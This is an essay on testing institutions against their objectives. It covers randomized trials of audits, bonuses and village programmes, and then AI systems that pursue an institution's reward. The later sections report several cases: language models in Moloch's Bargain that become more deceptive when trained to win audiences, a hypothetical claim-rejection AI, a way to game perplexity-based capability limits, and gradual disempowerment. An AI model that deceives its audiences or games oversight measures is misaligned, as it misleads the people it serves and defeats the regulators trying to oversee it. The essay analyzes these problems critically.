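*Agency* describes the framework as neutral about which goals people should have. But multiplying people's chances of achieving their goals favours equality over the total, a preference many people would dispute. Treating all goals equally causes a worse problem. Suppose one person wants to rob another, who wants to keep their money. If robberies succeed half the time, the two goals together score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the police stop every robbery, they score 0 × 1 = 0. *Agency* argues that the formula penalises societies that let destructive goals harm others, since the victims' chances fall, but the formula also penalises societies that stop those goals completely. Designers could leave robbery off the list of goals, but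 they would then be deciding which goals deserve to count.

*Agency* acknowledges that nobody can calculate the score for a real society, because the possible combinations of goals are effectively endless and billions of people affect each other's chances. The paper presents the score as a tool for studying small models. It may help expose the assumptions behind a rule in those models, but a government couldn't use it to choose between two budgets.

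### Can a procedure avoid taking sides?

People have to settle some ethical questions before they can use any procedure. Elections need a list of voters, which usually leaves out children and foreigners and always leaves out people not yet born. Futarchy needs a first formula, and a unanimity rule needs a starting point that stays in place until everyone agrees to change it. People can also capture a procedure, as a council chair can by choosing the order of the votes.

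Procedures still have an advantage over goals, because people who disagree about values can often agree on how to settle the disagreement. A religious voter and a secular one may accept the same election result for different reasons. Most participants in the Moral Graph experiment also accepted a result that went against them.

A procedure can also draw on the knowledge of people who stand to gain from an objective without letting them make the final decision. Dentists probably know more than anyone about the risks of teeth whitening. North Carolina could have asked them to report those risks, and let people who don't sell dental care decide how much risk customers may take for a lower price. Their decision would still favour either safety or low prices, but they would have had no business to protect.

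## Can institutions be tested scientifically against an objective?

North Carolina could also have tested its rule on teeth whitening by letting non-dentists offer the service in half of its counties, chosen by lottery, and comparing injuries and prices with those in the other half. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that governments should treat social reforms this way. They should try a programme, find out whether it works, and keep, change or drop it according to "the multiple imperfect criteria available".

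Campbell thought that most programmes of his time ended without an interpretable evaluation, and he put much of the blame on politics. Because politicians promote reforms as though they were certain to succeed, vague evidence is safer for them than clear evidence of failure. He called officials in this position "trapped" and ironically advised them to launch the reform in the very worst year, because the next one would probably be better anyway, and to collect testimonials from grateful clients. An official who wanted to learn from the reform would instead stress how serious the problem was, promise to try policy A for five years, and have policy B ready in case A failed.

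Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had a record 324 road deaths in 1955. In 1956 there were 284, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But the governor had acted because 1955 was so bad, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more normal one. The weather might also have improved, or more drivers might have bought seat belts. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross therefore looked at four similar states. Deaths fell there too in 1956, but over the next few years they fell faster in Connecticut. They concluded that the crackdown had some effect beyond the return to normal. It also led more people to drive with suspended licences, a harm the governor didn't mention.

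### Steps in a test

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether elected patient committees would improve its 400 rural clinics. A test would go roughly as follows:

1. State the objective precisely, for example that fewer children under five should die.
2. Choose the outcomes in advance, and publish them before anyone sees the results.
3. Build a comparison, for example by drawing lots for which 200 clinics get a committee first.
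4. Measure both groups in the same way.
5. Repeat the test elsewhere.

The comparison is necessary because nobody can observe the same clinic both with and without a committee. A lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. Chance still creates some difference, typically of about

s × √(2 ÷ n)

where s is how much clinics normally vary and n is the number in each group. This is a serious constraint on testing institutions, because a country may have thousands of patients but only a few dozen hospitals.

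Campbell suggested several ways to make lotteries acceptable. Drawing lots is a fair way to share a scarce benefit. In the trials of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, doctors injected some children with salt water, which was defensible because there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone. A government can also draw lots for pilot sites, or for the order in which places get a reform. If it must give the benefit to those in greatest need, it can set a sharp cutoff and compare people just above it with people just below.

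He also warned against changing how records are kept at the same time as the policy. When a new police chief in Chicago changed both, recorded petty thefts rose sharply while recorded murders barely changed. The rise in thefts probably came from better record-keeping.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

Corruption is hard to test because people hide it. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant averaging about $8,800. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected groups of neighbouring villages, 283 villages in all, and before work began his team told them that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

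When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten small holes in each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared each road's estimated cost with what the village had reported spending. Builders always lose some material, so the researchers also built four short roads to find out how much loss was normal.

In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of reported spending on the main materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with them. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 points in a trial of this size, so the fall of 8.5 points is reasonably good evidence that the audits reduced missing spending, though one version of the analysis put the fall at only 4.8 points. With ten villages in each group, chance would typically have produced a difference of about 15 points, too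 large for the effect to be detected. According to Olken, the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were missing receipts or improper tenders, which don't prove theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

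Olken tested a cheaper alternative at the same time, by inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%. Fewer wages went missing, but the invitations had no effect on missing spending on materials, which made up about three-quarters of the total. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, later argued that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was due, and had no effect where one was. They divided up the villages this way years after the original results came out, so their finding is a good reason to run a new trial but weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

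### Bonuses for tax collectors in Punjab

Olken's audits changed the chance of getting caught, whereas *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) tested a change in the reward itself. In Punjab, Pakistan, a three-person team collects property tax in each of 482 areas. The researchers assigned 218 of these areas by lottery to one of three bonus schemes for two years. The schemes paid teams an average of 30% of what they collected above a forecast based on past revenue, and many staff at least doubled their salaries.

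To check the results, surveyors interviewed more than 16,000 taxpayers and recorded the features of their properties that determine the tax. By the end of the second year, revenue was about 10% higher in areas with a bonus than in the others. Some schemes raised much more from that year's taxes than others.

| What determined the bonus | Extra revenue | Taxpayers' opinion of the tax office |
|---|---|---|
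| Revenue only | 16% | Little change |
| Revenue, adjusted for taxpayers' satisfaction and accurate assessments | 8% | Slightly better than under the other schemes |
| A wider set of criteria, with some discretion for managers | 4%, possibly due to chance | Lower for quality of service |

Rewarding more of what the government wanted therefore reduced the gain in revenue, and bought little in return.

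But the bonuses also affected bribes. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax and bribes the inspector to record only 2,000, which saves the owner 8,000. With a 30% bonus, the false record costs the inspector's team 2,400 in lost bonuses. If the two sides together would pay 1,000 to avoid the risk of discovery, they still gain from the deal, and the inspector will ask for a larger bribe. If they would pay 6,000, the deal is no longer worthwhile and the owner pays the full tax.

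Khan and colleagues found both responses. A small number of valuable properties were recorded at their true value, and their owners paid much more tax. Most owners paid no more tax but reported that the going rate for a bribe had risen by about 32%. The best scheme therefore depends on the government's objective. A finance minister who wants revenue without angering taxpayers would choose the simplest scheme. Someone who cares most about honest government might reject all three, even though each succeeded by the measure it rewarded.

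### Village institutions in Sierra Leone

The GoBifo project in Sierra Leone tried to make village institutions as a whole more democratic, rather than changing a single rule, as audits and bonuses do. It gave each village about $4,700 for local projects and six months of help, spread over several years, from trained organisers. Villages had to set up a development committee and give women and young adults a role in running projects. For instance, one of the three signatories on the village's bank account had to be a woman.

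In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) studied 236 villages, half of them chosen for the project by lottery. "Better institutions" can be measured in many ways, so they agreed their hypotheses with the project's staff in 2005 and fixed the exact measures in 2009, before analysing the results. With 60 measures and the usual 5% threshold, a project that did nothing would still appear to affect about three of them. Researchers who could choose what to report might present those three as evidence of success or failure. Casey and colleagues show that, without their plan, they could have reached two opposite conclusions about the project's effect on institutions, both wrong.

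The researchers measured, among other things, how villagers behaved after the project had ended. For example, they offered each village a grant that it had to match with its own money, and observed whether it could raise the funds. Some of the same economists returned in 2016, and *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports what had lasted.

| Difference between project villages and others | 2009 | 2016 |
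|---|---|---|
| Index of project activity, public goods and local economy | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Index of institutions, such as inclusion, trust and collective action | +0.03, possibly due to chance | +0.07 |
| Villages with a development committee | About +40 points | +17 points |
| Working public goods, out of 12 | 3.7 against 2.7 | 3.5 against 2.5 |

The two indexes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much villages normally differ. A rise of 0.20 would move an average village past about 8% of the others on a typical measure, and a rise of 0.07 past about 3%. So the project left useful buildings and busier markets but barely changed how villages made decisions. In 2009 women in project villages were no more likely than other women to attend or speak at meetings.

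The follow-up partly addresses the criticism that four years was too short to see institutions change. The effect became detectable but was still small after 11 years. It also can't all be credited to the original project, because some villages received further grants after 2010. Before analysing the new data, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were too optimistic, which is useful to know when policymakers decide whether to fund a trial.

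### The dispute over settler mortality

Researchers cannot randomly assign secure property rights to countries, so in 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson looked for something in history that approximated random assignment. They argued that European colonists settled where they could survive and built institutions there that protected property. They also argued that where disease killed many colonists, Europeans set up institutions to extract wealth, and that these often outlasted colonial rule. If so, colonists' death rates can help separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions.

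Their method, called instrumental variables, comes down to a division:

effect of institutions on income = (link between mortality and income) ÷ (link between mortality and institutions)

Across 64 former colonies, a one-unit rise in the log of settler mortality was associated with a score 0.61 points lower on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation, and with log income about 0.57 lower. Dividing the income difference by the protection difference gives 0.94, which implies that an extra point of protection makes a country about two and a half times as rich.

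In 2012, David Albouy objected that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. He also objected that the figures mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, labourers and bishops, in a way that favoured the theory. When he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became unreliable. The estimated effect of institutions is calculated by dividing by the size of that link, so if the link might be zero, the effect could be almost any size.

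Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They also found that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. Other economists pointed out that settlers brought schooling and skills as well as laws, so low mortality might have made countries richer in more than one way, a problem that better data can't solve.

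Plenty of other evidence supports the broad claim that institutions matter for prosperity, but the 0.94 figure is too fragile to base policy on. Even if it were exact, a government could learn little from it about which law to change. Olken's trial addressed a much smaller question, but an official can act on the result.

### Testing the match for new doctors

Designers can also test an institution before anyone uses it. The National Resident Matching Program assigns new American doctors to hospital training posts. In the 1940s hospitals competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation. A central system introduced in the early 1950s ended this. Doctors and hospitals now rank each other, and a fixed procedure turns the rankings into assignments.

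The system's designers aim for a stable result, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Such a pair would have good reason to make a private deal. There can be more than one stable result. Suppose Ann prefers City Hospital and Ben prefers Valley Hospital, while City prefers Ben and Valley prefers Ann. Each hospital gets its first choice if the hospitals make the offers, while each doctor gets their first choice if the doctors apply.

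By the mid-1990s students suspected that the procedure favoured hospitals. The program commissioned the economist Alvin Roth to redesign it, and he worked with Elliott Peranson. They took the real rankings from earlier years, ran a version of the procedure in which doctors apply to hospitals, and found that only about one doctor in a thousand would have gone to a different hospital. They also used these rankings to test how the procedure handled couples who wanted jobs near each other, since in theory couples can make a stable result impossible. The program used the new procedure from 1998.

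Evidence that stability matters came from Britain, where several regions tried different systems. Most of the unstable ones collapsed, while the stable ones survived. The regions also differed in other ways, so Roth and John Kagel recreated two of the systems in a laboratory, where the stable one was better at preventing early deals. In *How to build an institution* (2020), van Basshuysen describes such work as combining three roles: a designer who turns policy goals into a formal model, an engineer who refines it with experiments and computation, and a plumber who puts it into practice and fixes it.

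All this showed that the match was stable, but people might want other things from it too. In 2002 a group of doctors sued, alleging that the system held down their pay. Congress protected the match from such lawsuits in 2004.

### Do results travel?

Eva Vivalt collected results from more than 600 papers on 20 kinds of development programme. She found that, for a typical programme and outcome, an earlier result would correctly predict whether the next study's effect was positive or negative about 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Government-run programmes also had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. In Kenya, for example, hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did.

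Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials of "nudges", such as reminder letters, with 126 large-scale trials that two American organisations ran for governments, covering 23 million people. Nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 in the large-scale ones. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, which small studies can produce by luck, rather than to nudges working less well at scale. Publishing every trial would correct that part of the gap.

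Campbell had expected results to vary. He thought social scientists needed to repeat their experiments even more than physicists did, and wanted governments to keep evaluating a reform in each place that adopted it. Large trials are also feasible. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* describes how randomised trials of social programmes won support in the United States between 1970 and the early 2000s. Researchers at first believed, wrongly, that such trials had to be small and tightly controlled.

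Repeating an experiment can't fully show what will happen when everyone adopts a rule at once. If Indonesia audited every village road every year, it might run short of good auditors, and officials might learn whom to bribe. A government could test for these effects by auditing every village in some districts and few in others, but it would then be comparing districts, which are far fewer than villages.

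### Who picks the outcomes, and who reports them?

Someone has to choose a trial's objective. If the researchers in Punjab hadn't asked about bribes, the bonuses would have looked like an almost complete success. Campbell proposed letting political opponents add their own measures and argue about which matter most, with the basic records open to both sides. This still requires a value judgement, but it makes it harder for whoever runs the trial to hide one. A longer list of measures also needs the precautions that Casey and colleagues took against chance findings.

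Evaluators may also depend on the people they judge. Khan and colleagues mention an experiment by Esther Duflo and other economists that tested a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

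The Australian economist Nicholas Gruen wants to build this kind of independence into government generally. In *The Evaluator General*, he notes that a treasury manages the economy while a separate statistics office measures unemployment and inflation. He would extend this separation between "doing" and "knowing" down to schools, clinics and prisons. Evaluators would work alongside front-line staff, and their independence would protect honest findings from senior managers. His model is Toyota, which trained factory workers to measure and improve their own work. He opposes using inspectors to punish people for bad figures, because staff then tell their superiors what they want to hear, which he calls "accountability theatre".

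In the comments, the economist Paul Frijters objected to separating learning from doing, because people learn by doing. He also doubted that Toyota's methods would work outside Japan. Gruen replied that he was offering practical wisdom, not a causal theory, and that autonomy helps only within a well-organised system that gives it a purpose. Close cooperation between evaluators and staff would answer Frijters's point about learning, but evaluators who work beside the same teachers for years may not want to embarrass them. The Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors by lottery, is better evidence for independence than the analogy with Toyota.

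### Can anyone measure the gap between a proxy and its goal?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix raises a problem that independence can't solve. It concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score AI systems. To measure how far a system's objective departs from what people really want, a developer must first write down what that is. Anyone who could write it down would give it to the system as its objective. LaCroix concludes that, for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring misalignment is "impossible in principle".

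The same argument applies to institutions. If a ministry could reliably measure good schooling, it could pay schools for that instead of for test scores.

One reply is that a measure can be good enough to check a reward but unsuitable as the reward itself. It may cost too much to use everywhere, as digging up every road in Indonesia would, or it may be accurate only while nobody has a reason to distort it. Olken's team didn't mention the engineers' survey to villagers until the surveyors arrived. If village officials had known that money depended on those ten holes, they might have put more rock where they expected the engineers to dig. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI developers evaluate their systems, also treats an independent measure of the target as essential.

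The independent measure doesn't have to be perfect. Let

R = G + e and C = G + u

where R is the rewarded measure, C is the check, G is the goal, and e and u are their errors. If a lottery decides which schools get the reward, we can compare the two groups:

extra rise in R − extra rise in C = extra rise in e − extra rise in u

As long as the reward doesn't affect u, the left-hand side shows how much the reward has inflated R, even though nobody has observed G. Suppose exam results rise by 10 points in schools with a bonus and 2 points in schools without one. On a separate check test, given to a random sample of pupils with nothing at stake, results rise by 3 points and 2 points respectively. The bonus added 8 points to the exam results but only 1 to the check results, so about 7 of the 8 were probably inflation. The answer would be the same if the check test always scored pupils 5 points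 too low. Similarly, Olken's estimate of the share of money missing in each village depends on his assumptions about normal losses, but his estimate of the difference between audited and unaudited villages depends on them much less.

This answers only part of LaCroix's objection. If neither test measures curiosity, both scores can rise while curiosity falls, and comparing them won't reveal the decline. No finite set of checks can rule out every such omission, so LaCroix is right that nobody can certify how close an institution is to a complex objective. But a ministry choosing between two bonus schemes only needs to know which one does better on the things people have thought to check, and it can add another check when someone points out what is missing.

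The check must also stay unrewarded, but it is useless unless its results influence some decision. Campbell wanted evaluators to judge policies rather than individual administrators, because officials who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements. A head teacher has much less reason to cheat on a test that only helps decide whether a national scheme continues than on one that decides her own bonus. People who like the scheme would still have some reason to make it look good, so the ministry should vary the test and choose the pupils without warning.

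### Official evaluation in 2026

Governments pay for few such checks. A 2019 British government review of major projects worth £432 billion found that only 8% of that spending had good plans for evaluating its effects. The government set up an Evaluation Task Force in 2021 to improve this. Australia opened a Centre for Evaluation inside its Treasury in 2023, with A$10 million for its first four years. That is less than A$4 for every A$1 million the federal government spends, although departments also run their own evaluations.

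Since 2019, US law has required large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and publish evaluation plans, but it didn't protect the people who do the evaluations. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 90% of the staff of the Institute of Education Sciences, which had funded many of the country's trials in schools. In the same year Mexico closed CONEVAL, the council that evaluated its social programmes and measured poverty, and gave both tasks to the national statistics office. By Gruen's reasoning, a statistics office is a sensible place for those tasks, provided it can still publish results the government dislikes.

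## What changes when AI systems pursue an institution's reward?

Suppose a health insurer pays its claims department a bonus for every claim it rejects. Some clerks would reject more claims, others would approve a child's operation whatever the bonus, and one might phone a journalist. The bonus might take a year to change most decisions, and by then a regulator could have noticed the complaints. If the insurer instead trains an AI system to maximise rejections, the system can pursue that reward on every claim from its first day.

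Such a system would be directly aligned, because it does what the insurer wants, but it would still harm society. Edelman and colleagues argue that powerful AI can amplify an institution's bad incentives. One of their examples is a trading bot that follows the letter of financial regulations while violating the spirit of the market's rules. They add that elections and regulation take years or decades to correct such problems, while technology changes much faster. In the meantime, slow, stubborn or scrupulous staff often limit the damage, and an institution that replaces them with AI loses that protection.

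Human discretion isn't always helpful, though. Tax inspectors in Punjab used it to collect bribes, and some Chicago teachers used it to change students' test answers. A regulator could also test an AI system on thousands of invented claims before the insurer used it, which would be impractical with fifty clerks. And developers can train a system to refuse some instructions. The danger is greatest where the operator alone decides what the system will refuse.

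### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies have used AI to pursue their own rewards for years. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, chose which tweets to show by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's choices with what users said they wanted.

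The researchers recruited 806 American users that February. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
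| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The differences are in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than a plain list of recent tweets. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, the company's reward conflicted with what users said they wanted.

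The algorithm's tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, since people in a good mood seem more likely to come back.

An obvious remedy is to show people what they say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, largely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The researchers then put the calmer of two equally popular tweets first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also added a value that users hadn't asked for, so somebody at the platform would have to defend it.

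The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The effects it found on readers may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write. If writers have learned that anger attracts attention, even the list of recent tweets will be angrier, and the audit will understate the algorithm's effect.

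### Language models trained to win an audience

Twitter's algorithm could only choose among tweets that people had written, but a language model can write the message itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train these models to win customers, votes or attention.

El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained each of the two small models to write more like the winners and to predict the comments. They then had GPT-4o, a larger model, look for misleading claims in messages about products, candidates and events that hadn't appeared in training.

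| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

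Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article put the toll at at least 78. The study's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, but this was Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, so the great majority of its posts still passed the check.

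The gains in persuasion carried over to real people in the one task where El and Zou tested this. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The evidence on harm is less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age and income, instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements again became more common on average, but election disinformation didn't change. The main comparison is with models that had no extra training, so some of the increase could come from the training itself and not from selecting the winners. A fairer comparison would be with a copy trained on versions picked at random.

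The simulated customers also could not discover a lie. A real buyer whose watch case turns out to be plastic can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalise made-up claims. The results are therefore most worrying for claims that people can't easily check, or can check only after an election.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model of ethical competition, a supplier with a conscience can behave well and charge a little less, but that supplier knows what the choice is. A shopkeeper who leaves advertising to an AI system trained to increase sales may never learn that an advertisement contains a false claim, and so would have no chance to stop it on ethical grounds.

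A model's provider, rather than its operator, can supply some of that restraint. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its commercial service, the service rejected the election task on safety grounds. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell or to attract engagement. Such a restriction also does little to stop a company from training a freely downloadable model on its own computers, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

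### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from single companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because both depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. The paper also cites research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

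Suppose a finance ministry expects $10,000 of spending on a child's schooling to bring in an extra $15,000 in tax once the child starts work. The ministry gains $5,000 even if nobody there cares about children. If AI systems take over most jobs and the extra tax falls to $2,000, the ministry loses $8,000 on the same schooling. The child must then rely on voters and officials who value education for its own sake.

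People could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may simply lose business to companies that don't. The winners can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the means people would use to resist. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

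*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable, because unemployed people can still vote and workers can still strike long before AI replaces everyone. Governments might respond by restricting the technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to be difficult, because economic pressure to adopt AI would also affect politics and culture. That is plausible, but it's a prediction about politics, and people could notice mass unemployment much more easily than a slow change in who influences laws.

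It's also doubtful that being needed is what protects people. Plantation owners depended on the labour of enslaved workers but gave them almost no protection, because the workers weren't free to withhold it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Legal and political rights therefore seem to matter at least as much as economic usefulness.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. Several Gulf monarchies fund generous public services with oil revenue and allow their citizens little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the comparison is far from exact, but it suggests that citizens are more likely to keep their rights if those rights are secure before the new income arrives.

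### Steering technology

Governments could also try to influence which technologies companies develop. *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) argues that AI creates new conflicts between what markets reward and what is ethically valuable. Automation could greatly increase inequality, for instance, unless governments soften its effects or steer progress towards technology that complements workers. Korinek also mentions profitable systems that discriminate against people, manipulate them or reduce their autonomy.

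Suppose a care company can develop one of two systems. The first replaces carers, which earns the company $10 million and costs carers $3 million in wages. The second helps carers do their jobs, which earns the company $5 million and raises wages by $1 million. The company will choose the first, which also has the larger combined gain for the company and carers, at $7 million against $6 million. But if a dollar counts twice as much when it goes to a carer, the second system is better, with a weighted total of $7 million against $4 million.

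By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the government should allow the first system and compensate the carers through taxes. As before, this works only if the government actually changes the taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, carers who lose their jobs would also lose some of the influence they need to get compensation, which strengthens the case for steering. But steering would require officials to predict whether a technology will help workers or replace them before it exists. If they subsidised helpful technology, companies would describe their products as helpful to get the subsidy.

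### Choosing a measure of AI capability

Korinek's most far-reaching question is whether people should build AI that surpasses them in general intelligence. In November 2026, leading developers began arguing publicly about a practical part of that question, how to measure capability so that companies could agree on limits.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. It starts from the loss, which is

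loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If a model gives two pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is 2, using logarithms to base 2. Its perplexity is then 2², or 4, as though it had been guessing between four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower scores.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

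OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

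Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It may also improve on an earlier proxy, the amount of computing power used in training. A US executive order, since withdrawn, used computing power to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. That proxy has become less reliable as developers have found other ways to improve models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, which a count of computing power misses.

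Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, was more doubtful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* gives Anthropic's own figures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable. Developers improve a model after pretraining with reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect the loss score. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts the same kind of shift when a teacher's bonus depends only on test results.

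Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because it is a definite number. But they observe that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose companies agree not to go below a loss of 0.80, and one of them has a model that scores 0.70. If 1% of the test text contains a Z, and the company trains the model to treat those pieces as almost impossible, their loss might rise to 12. The average would then be

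0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 12 ≈ 0.81

so the model would appear to respect the limit while being nearly as useful as before. Schools and hospitals gamed their measures by looking better than they were, but here a company would gain by looking worse.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that equal steps in loss needn't be equal steps in ability, a problem that resembles the dispute over happiness scales. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 could matter far more than a fall from 0.95 to 0.90. A single limit can still work, because it only requires the scores to put models in the right order. But companies setting a series of limits couldn't judge from the scores alone how far apart to put them.

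Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other proposals, and could be part of a wider system. One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of such work that would still apply if companies relabelled their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit. This makes the rule harder to evade, but could discourage some safety research.

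Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. A company would find it harder to distort all three measures than just one, but someone would still have to decide what combination of results should trigger a pause.

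Both companies have charters that commit them to a public benefit, but they also compete for customers, and each would gain from a measure that restrained its rival more. Each company calculates its own figures. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor its measurements. For a limit on perplexity, outsiders would at least need to run every company's models on the same text, which the companies hadn't seen.
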